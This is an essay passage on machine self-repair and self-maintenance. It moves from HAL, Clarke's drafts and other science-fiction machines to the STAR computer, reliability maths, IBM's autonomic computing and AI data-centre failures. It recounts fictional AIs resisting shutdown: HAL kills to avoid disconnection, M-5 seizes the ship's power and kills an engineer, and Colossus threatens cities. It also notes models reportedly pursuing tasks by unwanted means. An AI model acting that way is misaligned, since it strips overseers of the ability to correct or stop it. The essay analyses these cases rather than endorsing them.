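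The film never settles whether HAL's report was a mistake or a trick. In the novel, HAL malfunctions because its orders to hide the purpose of the mission from Bowman and Poole conflict with its basic job of reporting information accurately. Dennett (2020), in *Did HAL Commit Murder?*, quotes the passage in which Clarke compares HAL to "a neurotic who could not observe his own symptoms". If that comparison is right, HAL fails at the first stage of self-repair, because it cannot detect that anything is wrong with itself. If HAL was lying about the antenna, its fault detection might have been working well.

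### Could HAL have carried on alone?

In both versions, HAL kills everyone aboard except Bowman. If it had killed him too, could it have kept the ship and itself in working order?

In the novel, HAL can remotely operate the pods, each of which has one pair of arms for heavy work, another for delicate work, and a turret of screwdrivers, saws and drills. With no crew to keep alive, HAL could also have stopped managing air, food and temperature, which take up much of its attention. So it could probably have done some repairs on the outside of the ship, including a few in case 3.

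Even replacing the AE-35 might have been difficult for HAL. Poole leaves his pod twenty feet from the antenna because its jets could buckle the dish, and he expects to work faster by hand than with the pod's arms. On the second trip, one of the nuts sticks. HAL would also have needed a way to move a spare card from storage into the pod.

HAL would have had more trouble making repairs inside the ship. The pods are spheres about nine feet across, so they could hardly move around the living quarters. In the novel, HAL's memory and processors are in a sealed room near the axis of the carrousel, the rotating drum that contains the crew's quarters, and neither the novel nor the film shows a robot that could work there. If a processor burned out, HAL would have had to do without it, unless the designers had wired in a spare. The STAR computer, which *Time* compared with HAL, could switch in its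 own standby units, but HAL never does this in the story.

The ship also has only three pods, and in both versions HAL loses one when it kills Poole. In the film, Bowman takes a second pod to recover Poole's body, so if HAL had kept him outside, only one would have remained in the bay.

HAL would probably have reached its destination all the same, mainly because little was likely to break. The novel's voyage from Jupiter to Saturn takes 167 days, and each spare AE-35 has a life expectancy of twenty years. A well-built machine can survive a short mission without being able to repair anything. Over several decades, however, the reactor, the pods and the processors would all wear out. HAL cannot make replacements (case 4), let alone draw on an industry to supply the materials (case 6).

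The way Bowman defeats HAL also depends on maintenance. He enters the room that holds HAL's higher functions and, in the film, removes the modules one by one while HAL pleads with him. HAL has no arm in the room to stop him. The designers presumably made the modules easy to remove so that people could service them, and this also lets Bowman take HAL apart. A computer that serviced itself would not need such a room, and without one its owners might have no way to disable it.

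In the novel, Bowman leaves HAL's automatic functions running instead of cutting the power, because the ship still needs them. In Clarke's sequel, *2010: Odyssey Two* (1982), a later expedition restarts HAL, which, like Xie's Dalek, could not have restarted itself. As a precaution, they secretly fit a device that can cut HAL's power by remote control.

### Socrates, Athena and the spare astronaut

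In an early draft, HAL is a walking robot called Socrates. Clarke prints the draft in *The Lost Worlds of 2001* (1972), a book of abandoned chapters and recollections. Socrates is roughly the size of a man, and the tool at the end of one arm includes a corkscrew and a beer-can opener. Before tending two hibernating astronauts, the robot twists off this tool and fits a padded hand in its place, as quickly as a photographer changes a lens.

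Socrates, the earlier version of HAL, can remove part of its own body and attach another, and it can recharge from a wall socket. The finished HAL can do less for itself. But Socrates's designer, Bruno Forster, says that in some ways it is no more intelligent than a bright monkey. As the drafts progressed, in Clarke's words, "HAL lost mobility but gained enormously in intelligence." The version best equipped to maintain itself was the least intelligent, which suggests that Clarke and Kubrick did not think self-maintenance and intelligence had to go together.

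Forster also separates reproduction from improvement. A visiting congressman repeats the old joke that people have one advantage over robots, which is that unskilled labour can make people. Forster thinks people will keep outbreeding robots for a while, but that it matters far more that robots will one day outthink people. He expects machines to be "designing their own successors" soon, with goals that humans might never understand.

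A senator asks Forster whether a robot could operate for thousands of years, or even millions. Forster is sure about thousands. He would not guarantee a million years with present materials, but he can imagine a nearly immortal machine whose thinking circuits are sealed inside something like diamond. Making parts that don't wear out is an alternative to self-repair, although it would work better for a memory crystal than for a knee joint or a power supply.

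In a later draft the ship's computer, Athena, can run Discovery by itself if everything goes to plan. One astronaut stays awake as its back-up because something unexpected is bound to happen in seven months. A second astronaut backs him up, since Clarke writes that the man needs a back-up at least as badly as Athena does.

Athena applies this way of thinking to the crew. In one version an astronaut named Whitehead dies when his runaway pod hits the antenna and tears it loose. Bowman tries to wake Poole from hibernation to take Whitehead's place, but Poole dies soon afterwards. Athena reports that all of Poole's systems are "No-Go" and that it will be necessary to "replace him with a spare unit".

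The ship carries hibernating people for much the same reason that it carries extra circuit cards. Athena refuses to let Bowman go after the drifting antenna because a directive forbids leaving the ship unattended. He has to alter Athena's program first, and the antenna drifts further away while he does so. Athena is good at replacing parts but can't recognize that a staffing rule is now getting in the way of saving the ship.

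### Minsky, Good and the networks that grow

Two scientists who advised Kubrick also contributed to the theory of machine intelligence. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, visited the set as a consultant. *HAL's Legacy* (Stork, 1998), a collection of essays comparing HAL with real computers, includes an interview with him called "Scientist on the Set". I. J. Good, the statistician whose 1965 paper introduced the idea of an intelligence explosion, advised Kubrick on supercomputers.

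Both men appear in the novel's imagined past. Clarke writes that in the 1980s Minsky and Good showed how neural networks could be generated automatically, or "self replicated", according to any learning program. A neural network is a system of simple connected units, loosely modelled on nerve cells, whose connections change as it learns. In the novel, this discovery allowed engineers to grow artificial brains in a process resembling the development of a human one.

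"Self replicated" could easily mislead a reader who knows about Good's argument or von Neumann's self-copying machines. The phrase seems to mean that the network builds up its own structure as it learns. The passage does not describe a HAL that can make another HAL or design something better than itself. HAL computers are extremely expensive, and only a few exist. By the definitions used for the six cases, a network building up its own structure is neither self-reproduction nor self-improvement.

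The passage raises a problem for repair. According to the novel, nobody will ever know the exact details of such a brain, and they would be "millions of times too complex for human understanding" in any case. An engineer couldn't fix HAL's mind the way they might fix a power supply, by comparing it with its circuit diagram, because nobody could follow a diagram of HAL's mind. Mission Control hopes to find the trouble by disconnecting HAL and analysing its program. If the novel is right about the brain, it's hard to see how this would work unless the trouble lies in the orders people have given HAL, which turns out to be the case.

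Good's explosion is mostly missing from the finished story. The nearest thing to it is a remark that computing has had three breakthroughs, in the 1940s, the 1960s and the 1980s, and that many people are already worried about the next. But the breakthroughs come every twenty years, with no sign of the intervals shrinking, and people made all of them. HAL belongs to a world with rapid progress and one frightening computer, not to one in which computers have taken over the progress. Forster's remark about machines designing their successors would have brought in Good's idea, but it disappeared along with Socrates. (Clarke and Kubrick began these drafts in 1964, the year before Good's paper came out, so they may have arrived at the idea independently.)

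### Other machines that do without people

HAL's hardware rarely needs attention. Other writers centred their stories on upkeep, energy or reproduction, and some made one of these the turning point.

The clearest early example is "Automata", a story by S. Fowler Wright, published in *Weird Tales* in 1929. According to *Robot Evolution and the Fate of Humanity*, technology in the story keeps accelerating until machines no longer depend on people to service them. The machines then reproduce and design their own offspring, and humanity dies out. This comes close to making independence from human mechanics the threshold of a singularity, decades before writers used the word for anything of the kind. But the machines also have to become able to reproduce and then to improve themselves, and neither ability follows automatically from self-maintenance.

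In E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" (1909), people live underground in separate rooms, and a worldwide Machine supplies their food, air, music and conversation. The Machine has a Mending Apparatus that repairs faults. When a young man named Kuno escapes to the surface through a gap in a tunnel, the apparatus closes the gap and sends out long white worm-like tubes that drag him back.

The decline begins with odd noises in the music, then bad fruit and foul bathwater. People complain about each small defect for a while, then get used to it. When the beds stop appearing, the committee in charge admits that the Mending Apparatus itself needs repair. The public sympathises and agrees to wait patiently for it to recover. It doesn't, and the whole civilisation dies.

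In Forster's "The Machine Stops", the machine that does the repairs is the last one anybody checks, and when it fails, all the other faults begin to accumulate. People are also part of the cause, because each attendant knows only a small part of the Machine and nobody understands the whole. Self-repair leaves people less able to manage without the Machine, though it still depends on them.

Philip K. Dick's "Autofac" (1955) comes much closer to case 6. After a war, a network of automatic factories continues to mine, manufacture and deliver goods to the survivors, who want to produce things for themselves. The network will shut down only when human production resumes, but that can't happen while the factories are taking all the raw materials. The survivors attract a factory's attention by complaining that its milk is "pizzled", a meaningless word that fits none of the factory's categories of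 complaint.

They eventually set two factories fighting over a pile of scarce tungsten. The fighting wrecks the network, but machinery deep inside a ruined factory still fires out small metal capsules. One breaks open and its contents begin to assemble a miniature factory. The autofac can maintain and reproduce itself and is nearly self-sufficient, but it shows no sign of growing more intelligent or of wanting anything beyond the job people gave it. Vinge would not call this a singularity, but von Neumann might have, since human affairs could not go on as before.

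*Colossus*, a 1966 novel by D. F. Jones, filmed in 1970, is about a machine that depends on people but can force them to help. The United States gives a computer control of its nuclear weapons and seals it inside a mountain with its own source of power, so that no enemy can interfere with it, but this also keeps its designers out. Colossus links up with a similar Soviet computer, quickly surpasses its makers' knowledge, and launches missiles when people try to break the connection.

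Colossus cannot mine metal or build computers. To get a larger installation, it orders people to build one and threatens to destroy cities if they refuse. In practice, this gives it much of what an automated industry would. But it could not survive for long if it killed everyone, so it is not self-sufficient in the sense used here. It is closer to the situation Kaczynski feared, except that people obey the machine because it threatens them with missiles rather than because it is convenient.

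The story most like the power-supply example is "The Ultimate Computer", a *Star Trek* episode first broadcast on March 8th 1968, a few weeks before *2001* opened. The starship Enterprise tests M-5, a computer meant to do the crew's work. M-5 starts to draw extra power for no obvious reason, and turns off electricity and life support in unoccupied parts of the ship. After it destroys an unmanned freighter, the captain orders his crew to take it offline, but a force field now protects it. When an engineer tries to disconnect its power source, M-5 connects itself directly to the ship's engines, killing him.

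M-5 has found another source of power before losing the first, which makes this a version of case 2 and a piece of self-maintenance, although it has repaired nothing. Human engineers built the engines, and somebody would still have to refuel and service them. Yet that one connection stops the crew from switching the computer off for at least the length of a battle, and even this brief independence from people is long enough for it to kill dozens on another ship and everyone aboard a third.

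The captain defeats M-5 by talking to it. When M-5 says that its purpose is to protect lives, he points out that it has committed murder, and it shuts itself down as punishment, even though it still has the means to stay on. An engineer could not rely on this as a safety method.

Of these stories, Isaac Asimov's "The Last Question" (1956) extends furthest into the future. It starts in 2061 with Multivac, a giant computer that adjusts and corrects itself because no human could do so quickly or well enough. But human attendants still feed it data and translate its answers. Two of them, who have been drinking, ask it whether anyone can reverse entropy, the gradual loss of the universe's usable energy. Multivac replies that it does not have enough data.

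The more important change comes later, when each computer designs and builds a better successor without human help. This continues for an immense length of time, and people keep asking the same question. After the last stars have gone out and humanity has merged with the final computer, the computer finds the answer and restarts the universe. Asimov treats self-correction as an early convenience and self-improvement as what transforms history. The remaining problem is energy, since even a perfect machine that can replace every part of itself will eventually run out.

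These stories combine the abilities in different ways. Dick's factories reproduce but do not become cleverer. Colossus does become cleverer, though it cannot build anything, and Forster's Machine repairs itself for years before it collapses. In "Automata" and "The Last Question", one ability eventually follows another, but only because the writers plotted it that way.

### What HAL taught people to expect

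HAL influenced some of the people who built real machines. Danny Reviews' *HAL's Legacy* remarks that many contributors to Stork's book clearly found the film inspiring. Those contributors had agreed to write about HAL, so they were not typical even of computer scientists. Still, few fictional machines have had a book of essays comparing their abilities, one by one, with the state of research.

Journalists used HAL to judge progress in artificial intelligence. The novel dates HAL's activation to January 12th 1997, and the press marked the occasion by asking what had gone wrong. The Los Angeles Times (1997) reported that the smartest computers could not tell a cat from a dog, let alone hold a conversation. It recalled that Minsky had told *Life* magazine in 1970 to expect a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. Its abilities would include reading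 Shakespeare, playing office politics and greasing a car.

Garfinkel made the comparison in more detail, covering speech recognition, lip-reading, vision, language understanding and common sense. He found programs that could do pieces of what HAL does, but none that combined them or coped with unfamiliar situations. Lip-reading was never a serious forecast, because Clarke did not believe that computers would ever do it. The scene is in the film only because Kubrick insisted on it for dramatic effect.

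Computers have since passed most of these tests. They hold conversations, describe photographs and easily tell a cat from a dog. They still depend on people for electricity and replacement parts, much as they did in 1997. The comparison with HAL drew much more attention to talking and seeing than to maintenance. *HAL's Legacy* is a partial exception, because it has a chapter on reliable computing and fault tolerance, whose title, "Foolproof and incapable of error?", quotes HAL's own boast.

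Critics of HAL's influence have a different complaint, that it taught people to look for malice and consciousness in machines. Dennett gives the example of a Philadelphia newspaper that reported in 1981 that a robot had killed a repairman at a factory in Japan. The death was a result of unsafe maintenance. The man had entered the workspace of a faulty mechanical arm without shutting it down properly, and the arm pushed him against a gear-cutting machine. Machines kill workers somewhere every day, and Dennett thinks this death made the news in America because the public imagined that a robot might have a mind and evil intentions.

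Stories about murderous artificial creatures are much older than HAL, and nothing in the report of the accident points to *2001* in particular, so it would be unfair to blame HAL for all of this. HAL is also a poor example of malice, though people who remember its red eye and calm voice better than the plot may think of it as evil. In the novel, HAL receives contradictory orders, breaks down under the strain, and kills when it believes disconnection would end its existence. The film explains less, but HAL never seems to hate anyone and says it is protecting the mission.

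The charge about consciousness is stronger. Clarke describes HAL's inner conflict from the inside, and in its death scene in the film, HAL says it is afraid. In an introduction to Dennett's essay, David Stork asks whether it would be ethical to disconnect a talking robot that looks after a lonely old person, which might become a serious question. But a machine can resist being switched off without feeling fear, as long as it has a task it cannot finish while off and a way to interfere with the switch.

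Dennett offers one reason to connect self-maintenance with having a mind. He imagines extending Deep Blue, the chess computer, so that it could operate in the wider world. It would have to manage many projects, including its own maintenance, and so would need to monitor its habits of thought. Dennett argues that it would have to form beliefs about its beliefs and desires about its desires. He considers this a precondition for moral responsibility, and HAL appears to meet it.

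A machine may need self-awareness to look after itself in a complicated and changing environment, but simpler kinds of repair, such as a relay switching to a spare power supply, do not require it. HAL's self-awareness does not help it much, since it speaks articulately about its enthusiasm for the mission but is wrong about whether it is working properly.

Stork thought in 2020 that for quite some time the guilty intent behind any harm from AI would belong to a power-hungry person misusing it, not to an evil machine. The Hugging Face incident involved neither. OpenAI's models pursued a task that people had set them, but used means that nobody wanted. The novel's HAL is similar in that it is also trying to carry out its instructions. A viewer who saw HAL as simply a murderer would miss this resemblance.

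The film may mislead people most about maintenance. It makes an intelligent machine's survival look as if it depends on whether people can switch it off. The ship, Discovery, is spotless, its reactor never falters, and the one part that HAL reports as failing turns out to have nothing wrong with it.

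## How real computers repair themselves

The first missions to the outer planets would take up to eleven years, according to *Time*, and even the most reliable computers of the day would almost certainly lose some parts long before the end. News of a fault near Neptune would take four hours to reach Earth, and by then the spacecraft might have missed a crucial manoeuvre. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory had been looking for a solution since 1961. It developed STAR, a self-repairing computer that began operating in 1969 and that *Time* compared with HAL.

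*The STAR (Self-Testing And Repairing) Computer* (Avizienis, Gilley and colleagues, 1971) describes two ways of protecting a computer against broken parts. One is to run several copies of each part at once and take the majority answer, so that a single fault does not affect the result. The other is to run one copy, detect when it fails, and switch to a spare. Early calculations suggested that spares could make a computer last at least ten times as long, whereas typical designs with three voting copies did not double its life. Spares also use no electricity while off and may wear out more slowly.

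Voting worked well enough on shorter missions. *State-of-the-Art Assessment of Testing and Testability of Custom LSI/VLSI Circuits* (Breuer and Carlan, 1982) gives the example of the guidance computer on the Saturn V, the rocket that took astronauts to the Moon. The computer's designers wanted a 99 per cent chance of it surviving a 250-hour mission, and thought that an unprotected computer would have only a 63 per cent chance. They triplicated the central logic and had voting circuits compare the results. The version of STAR intended for a spacecraft needed a 95 per cent chance of lasting 100,000 hours, or more than eleven years. Over that time, two of three copies might well fail and could then outvote the good one.

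### A repair in STAR, step by step

STAR had separate units for arithmetic, logic, control, memory, and input and output. For most units, one copy was switched on at a time and one or more spares were switched off. A unit called the test-and-repair processor, or TARP, monitored the others.

To repair itself, the computer first had to detect an error, so the designers built a check into every number. The method resembles casting out nines, which bookkeepers used to catch mistakes in sums. Each 32-bit word contained a 28-bit number and four check bits. The computer divided the number by 15 and subtracted the remainder from 15 to get the check value, so the remainder and the check value should always add up to 15. For the number 100, the remainder is 10 and the check value is 5. If a faulty circuit turned 100 into 101, the remainder would become 11, the total would be 16, and the word would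 fail the test.

This catches any fault that alters a single bit, because it changes the number by a power of two, which is never a multiple of 15. It would miss a fault that turned 100 into 115. The computer tested each word as it travelled along the bus, the shared wires that connect the units, so programs did not have to pause.

The check works for addition and other arithmetic, but not for logical operations, such as comparing two words bit by bit. STAR therefore ran two logic processors side by side, and each signaled when its output differed from what appeared on the bus. Instructions used another code, in which each four-bit group of the operation code had to contain exactly two ones.

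A valid word can still come from the wrong unit or arrive at the wrong moment. To catch these errors, each unit sent the TARP short status messages, for example to report that it had just put something on the bus or finished writing to memory. The TARP knew which instruction was running, so it could predict which messages should arrive from which units. A missing or unexpected message counted as an error.

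The second step was to find the faulty unit. The TARP could usually narrow the error down to one unit by comparing the messages it received with the ones it should have received. It then stopped the computer.

Next, STAR retried the program from a saved point. Programs regularly recorded these "rollback" points and stored the contents of the working registers in two memory units in case one failed. After an error, the TARP reset every active unit and restarted the program from the last rollback point. If a passing disturbance, such as a burst of radiation, had caused the error, the second attempt would succeed and the repair would use up no parts.

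Returning to an earlier point in a program can be dangerous, because some actions must happen only once. For example, a spacecraft that has just fired its engine should not fire it again when its computer goes back. STAR's supervising software kept track of such actions.

If the same unit went wrong again, the TARP turned off that unit's power, turned on a spare, reset the computer and returned to the rollback point. Replacing a memory unit took longer because the spare started empty and software had to load its contents. The spare could take over the old unit's assigned name, so programs could keep using the same addresses.

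STAR replaced a broken unit first, and its software then tried to work out how much of the old unit was still usable. This is quick, and on a spacecraft speed may matter more than knowing why the unit failed. But if the cause lies outside the unit, the spare may fail too, as with Clarke's blown fuse. Time noted that STAR could not cope if parts failed faster than it could replace them.

A power cut makes every unit fail at once, so STAR could not save the blackjack game by replacing a single faulty unit. Instead, the TARP had a "disaster restart" wired into its circuits, which could begin without a program. It also kept its record of how the memory units were arranged in storage that did not need electricity. STAR could therefore resume the game once the power was back.

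### The unit that carries out the repairs

A fault in the TARP would be worse than a fault in any other unit, because the TARP might then discard healthy units or ignore broken ones. The designers could not have the TARP monitor itself as it monitored the other units, so for this unit alone they used voting, an idea they owed to von Neumann. Three copies of the TARP ran all the time, with two more as spares, and two of the three running copies had to agree on any action.

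When one copy disagreed with the other two, they first tried to correct it by resetting its internal state to match theirs. If it still disagreed, they switched it off and started a spare. Algirdas Avižienis, the engineer who led the project, told Time that the majority then "brainwashes a spare with what it knows". Since the computer needed at least three copies of this unit, the team also tried to make the unit as simple as possible so that it had fewer parts that could fail.

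The vote controlled the power switches, which were harder to protect. All the units, including the spares, stayed connected to the buses, and a unit without power put out only zeros. STAR could therefore replace a unit by switching power from it to a spare. This needed one switch for each unit, saved power and isolated a badly damaged unit from the rest. The switches were magnetic, and their control windings were arranged to count the votes, so there was no separate vote counter that could break.

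But this arrangement made every repair depend on the switches and the buses. If a switch stuck in the "on" position, a faulty unit could keep putting nonsense on the bus, and the TARP could not stop it even if all three copies agreed. If a short circuit blocked the bus, every spare would be useless, because it would have to communicate over the same wires as the unit it replaced. The switches and buses were part of STAR's hard core, the part that must work for any repair to happen. The designers used duplicate components to guard against short circuits, but in 1971 Avizienis and colleagues still listed making the switches and buses immune to faults as a subject for research.

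Each unit's switch was part of the unit's own power supply, which is the most interesting detail for a HAL-like computer. If a supply failed, the unit would stop sending messages, the TARP would detect their absence, and a spare unit would start up with its own supply. STAR could therefore lose a power supply and keep running without anyone repairing it, but not if it lost the electricity that fed all the supplies. The drawings in *Self-Testing and Repairing Computer* (Avizienis, 1970), a patent filed in 1967, include a main power line.

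The laboratory also studied how a computer like STAR could maintain the rest of a spacecraft. It would monitor the instruments and other equipment, switch in spares, and sometimes have one device take over another's job. Avizienis and colleagues concluded that fully automatic maintenance of a complex spacecraft was feasible. They had tested this on a simplified model of a spacecraft for the outer planets, but NASA cancelled the mission before anyone could try it on a real one.

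### What spares can and cannot do

Whether spares are worth carrying depends partly on how often the computer succeeds in using them. Engineers call this *coverage*, which *Program for Computer-Aided Reliability Estimation* (Mathur, 1972) defines as the probability that a system recovers, given that a failure has occurred. Mathur had worked on STAR, and his program let designers calculate a system's chances of survival with many arrangements of spares.

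Suppose that a spacecraft has one working power supply and S spares, which are switched off and cannot fail until they are switched on. A working supply fails at an average rate of r times a year, and the coverage is c. The probability that the spacecraft still has a working supply after t years is

R(t) = e^(−rt) × Σ (c r t)^k / k!, summed from k = 0 to k = S.

The formula adds up the chances of surviving with no failures, one failure, two failures, and so on up to the number of spares. For a steady failure rate, the chance of exactly k failures is e^(−rt) × (rt)^k / k!. Reliability Analytics' *Reliability and Effective Failure Rate of "n-m" Standby Redundant Units* explains that each extra failure requires one more switch. Surviving k failures therefore takes k successful switches in a row, so c appears k times.

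The table gives the results when rt = 1, meaning that one failure is expected during the mission.

| Spares | Every switch works (c = 1) | Nine in ten work (c = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| One | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Two | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Three | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 0.90 |

The first spares help a great deal, even with imperfect coverage. With two spares, the chance of survival rises from 0.37 to 0.92 if switching always works, and to 0.85 if it works nine times in ten. At the lower coverage, a third spare adds only about 0.04, and further spares add hardly anything more. Even an unlimited supply with a coverage of 0.9 is slightly worse than two spares with perfect coverage. Breuer and Carlan make the general point that enough copies could in theory make a system as reliable as anyone wanted, but that coverage sets a limit in practice.

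Imperfect coverage raises the chance of failure by an even larger factor when parts are reliable. One of Mathur's worked problems has a twelve-year mission and failure rates between 0.01752 and 0.0876 a year, so rt lies between about 0.2 and 1. At the lower rate, a unit with two spares and perfect coverage has a 0.13 per cent chance of failing during the mission. With a coverage of 0.9, the chance is about 2.2 per cent, roughly sixteen times as high. Almost all of that risk comes from repairs going wrong rather than from running out of spares.

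The formula describes one kind of unit, but a computer needs every kind to work. If a computer had eight kinds, each with two spares and the values in the table, its chance of survival would be 0.92 to the eighth power, or about 0.51. With a coverage of 0.9, it would be 0.27.

These figures are probably too hopeful for a real spacecraft. They assume that failures are independent, although one power surge might destroy several supplies, and that the failure rate stays constant, although old equipment tends to fail more often. Spares can also deteriorate while they are off. Taylor, Weatherbee and Williams (1971) allowed for this in *A System Reliability Analysis for Stand-by Spares with Non-Zero Unpowered Failure Rates*, but they assumed that the computer would detect every failure and always switch successfully, which they admitted made their results optimistic. The basic model in *Fault-Tolerant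 Computing* (Iyer, Patel and colleagues, 1991) still assumed perfect switching, with a warning to change the formula if the switch could fail.

STAR's designers did not know how often the new components for the flight version would fail, so they did not predict how long it would last. They estimated only how it would compare with the simpler computer that had guided two spacecraft to Mars in 1969, assuming both used the same kind of parts.

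However good the coverage, each permanent failure uses up a spare that people built and installed before launch. STAR therefore belongs to case 2 of the six versions of the power-supply repair. It could never reach case 4 because it had no way of making anything, and more spares would only have delayed its eventual failure. A retry after a passing disturbance uses no spares, so the computer can repeat it as often as necessary. Neumann, Goldberg and colleagues (1973) surveyed the field for the American military in *A Study of Fault-Tolerant Computing* and were generally optimistic. They thought that many systems could be made dependable by devoting just 10 to 40 per cent of the hardware to handling faults. One of the few gaps they found in hardware design was in keeping a machine running for a very long time without human maintenance.

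Later machines could repair some damage without a spare. In 2003, a computer aboard the Australian satellite FedSat detected a fault caused by stray radiation, analysed it and restored itself to full working order, according to Kurzweil Library's news item *Computer, heal thyself* (2004). Its chips had internal connections that software could rewrite after manufacture. If radiation scrambles the connections, the computer can presumably reload them as often as needed. Reloading cannot fix a burned-out chip or a broken power supply.

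### Ordinary servers and the problem of the backup

By the end of the twentieth century, a version of the power-supply example had become routine on Earth. Servers that businesses could not do without often had duplicates of their most important parts, including processors, cooling fans and power supplies. These were usually "hot" spares, which are already running and can take over almost at once, whereas a "cold" spare, like STAR's, has to start up first. If one power supply fails, the other keeps the server running until a technician replaces the broken one.

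Decades after STAR, Avižienis complained in *Dependable Systems of the Future* that computers protected electricity grids and transport networks but had no proper protective system of their own. In one well-regarded design for switching between two processors, three hardware modules and four software modules all had to work for the switch to happen, and none of them was protected. Most ordinary processors did not check their own arithmetic. Some could previously run in pairs, with one checking the other, but Intel withdrew this feature in 1998 without explanation.

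Avižienis proposed a separate layer of simple hardware that would monitor the rest of the computer, much as the immune system works without conscious thought. He seems to have taken the problem of power seriously this time. The protective layer would have its own fault-tolerant power supply, and the small part that started and stopped the computer would also have a battery so that it stayed on at all times. If the main power failed, that part could restart the computer when power returned.

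The battery powers only the part that manages the recovery. A HAL-like computer would still need a second power supply to run on while it made a replacement.

### IBM and the computer that heals itself

Software also needed repair. By 2001, businesses were running so much of it on so many connected machines that keeping it all working had become a major expense. Scientific American's *Autonomic Computing* cited a University of California, Berkeley, study that put labour costs at three to eighteen times equipment costs. A third to a half of total spending went on preventing crashes or recovering from them.

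In March 2001, Paul Horn, IBM's head of research, proposed that computers should manage themselves. He called this *autonomic computing*, after the part of the nervous system that regulates heartbeat and body temperature without conscious effort. IBM turned his speech into a manifesto and reportedly distributed as many as 75,000 copies, according to *Autonomic Attributes and the Grand Challenge* (2004).

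In *The Vision of Autonomic Computing*, Kephart and Chess (2003) divide autonomic computing into four abilities. An autonomic system would install and configure its own components, tune itself to run better, heal itself, and protect itself against attack. Healing is self-repair. Tuning is a modest kind of self-improvement, because a database that adjusts its own settings might become somewhat faster but would be no better at designing databases. The two IBM researchers expected the distinctions between the four abilities to blur eventually into a general idea of self-maintenance. This may be convenient for an engineer, but it loses the difference between self-repair and self-improvement, which matters for the singularity.

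In their main example, the machine would find the fault and a person would fix it. A company's accounting system installs an upgrade of five software modules. A few minutes later, automatic tests find wrong results in three of them, and the system goes back to the old version. A diagnostic program then analyzes the log files and the connections between the modules to identify which of the three is at fault. It sends a report to a software developer, who fixes the module.

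The system has detected the fault, restored the lost function and found the cause, which is more than STAR attempted before replacing a unit. This is self-repair by the definition used for the six cases. But it works by returning to something people wrote earlier, and a person still has to fix the defective module. If the fault were already known, the system could install an existing patch, which a person would also have written. Kephart and Chess expected people to make fewer and higher-level decisions over time, but still to choose the goals.

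Other groups had more limited aims, and some had working examples. At Stanford University, Armando Fox's team redesigned the software of a satellite ground station so that each part could restart separately. The station still broke down, but it recovered in six seconds instead of thirty. The Berkeley group built an email system with an "undo" function. If an administrator made a mistake or a virus spread, a person could return the system to an earlier state, correct the problem, then replay everything that had happened since. The undo data for 1,270 users filled three large disks a year. The method resembles STAR's rollback, except that a person decides when to go back and what to change.

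At the first international conference on the subject, reporters asked IBM's researchers whether they were building a HAL. InternetNews' *A Modern Day HAL?* reports that Steve White, who managed part of the project, replied by comparing it to cameras. They once demanded technical skill, he said, and most had since become point-and-click, yet "none of the manual functions have been taken away". Network Computing's *In HAL's Footsteps* (2005) likewise assured readers that IBM wanted computers to heal themselves but was not trying to create a real HAL.

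IBM's toolkit became the subject of an article about HAL. According to its introduction, quoted by OSNews, the article shows how HAL could use IBM components to predict equipment failures, learn to sing and go insane. The article seems to have been a Halloween joke, but failure prediction was a serious part of autonomic computing, and HAL claims to predict the failure of the antenna unit.

David Patterson, one of the leaders of the Berkeley group, thought the comparison pointed to a real danger. He did not want computers to hide their workings from the people who ran them, and he preferred the starship Enterprise's computer to HAL because engineers could still get inside it and understand it. White's answer about manual controls addresses only part of this danger. An operator may have every control available and still not know which one to use if the system has run itself for years and nobody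 has needed to learn how it works.

Behar, in *Computer, Heal Thyself*, calls HAL probably the best-known warning about self-aware, self-maintaining computers. HAL is an odd example of self-maintenance, since the astronauts do nearly all the maintenance. Behar takes a better example from Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist at the University of Texas. In the stock market crash of 1987, automated trading programs sold shares as prices fell and helped push them down further. The programs were not broken. A self-managing network could get into similar trouble if each part responded sensibly to a local problem but the responses together made things worse. Fault detection that looks for broken parts would miss this kind of problem.

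### Robots that fetch their own energy

Some very simple machines have found their own electricity, which neither STAR nor IBM's systems had to do. In the late 1940s, the neurophysiologist William Grey Walter built two small wheeled robots in Bristol and called them tortoises. Each had a light sensor, a touch sensor and a circuit with only two valves, the glass components that preceded transistors. A tortoise with a charged battery moved towards moderate light but turned away from bright light. When the battery ran low, bright light no longer repelled it, so it headed for a lamp inside its hutch, where it could recharge.

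The falling voltage changed how the tortoise's circuit responded to light, and Walter had placed the lamp where it would guide the tortoise to recharge. The tortoise needed no plan or awareness that its power was low. Walter also supplied the hutch and the mains electricity, and repaired the robots when they broke. At least in a prepared room, a machine needs almost no intelligence to get energy.

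Changing a battery is mechanically harder than driving up to a charger. In July 2025, the Chinese company UBTech showed a humanoid robot, the Walker S2, that removes a spent battery from its own back and fits a charged one. The company says this takes about three minutes and the robot can stay on throughout. It has two batteries, and one powers it while it changes the other. A HAL-like computer would need a similar arrangement.

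The Walker S2, which swaps its own battery, comes closest of the machines in this section to case 3, in which a robot fits a stored spare. But the battery it removes is empty, not broken, and the robot's makers designed it to come out easily. People build the batteries and the charging station, and they would have to repair or replace a worn wrist joint. A robot that could replace its battery but not its hand would stop working the first time the hand failed.

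### Failures in AI data centres

The computers that train large AI models are probably the most important test of self-repair today, because they are too big to avoid failures. A training run may use many thousands of graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most of the calculation, working in step on the same problem. When one fails, the whole run usually has to stop.

In its 2024 report on the model Llama 3, Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions over 54 days on a cluster of 16,384 GPUs, or about one every three hours. Faulty GPUs caused 148 of them, and the GPUs' high-speed memory caused another 72. Software bugs accounted for 54, network switches and cables for 35, unplanned maintenance of individual machines for 32, and power supplies for three.

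In a real and very advanced AI system, a power supply failed about once every eighteen days. This was one of the rarer causes of trouble, which suggests that HAL's designers had more reason to worry about the processors. The counts include only failures that interrupted training, so they would exclude a case where a server with two supplies lost one and kept running.

Meta's software handled nearly all the interruptions automatically, and people had to intervene significantly only three times. The method is similar to STAR's. The training program regularly saves its state, and after a failure the system leaves out the bad machine and restarts from the last saved point. The cluster still spent more than 90 per cent of the time doing useful training. In 2025 ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, reported 97 per cent for a three-month run on 9,600 GPUs.

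These percentages can make the machines seem more independent than they are. The self-repair is limited to the software, which restores the training run by using up spare GPUs but does not fix the faulty ones. A technician eventually has to find the right server, pull it out, and replace the part or send it away. Otherwise, a cluster losing a few GPUs every day would shrink until it had too few to continue.

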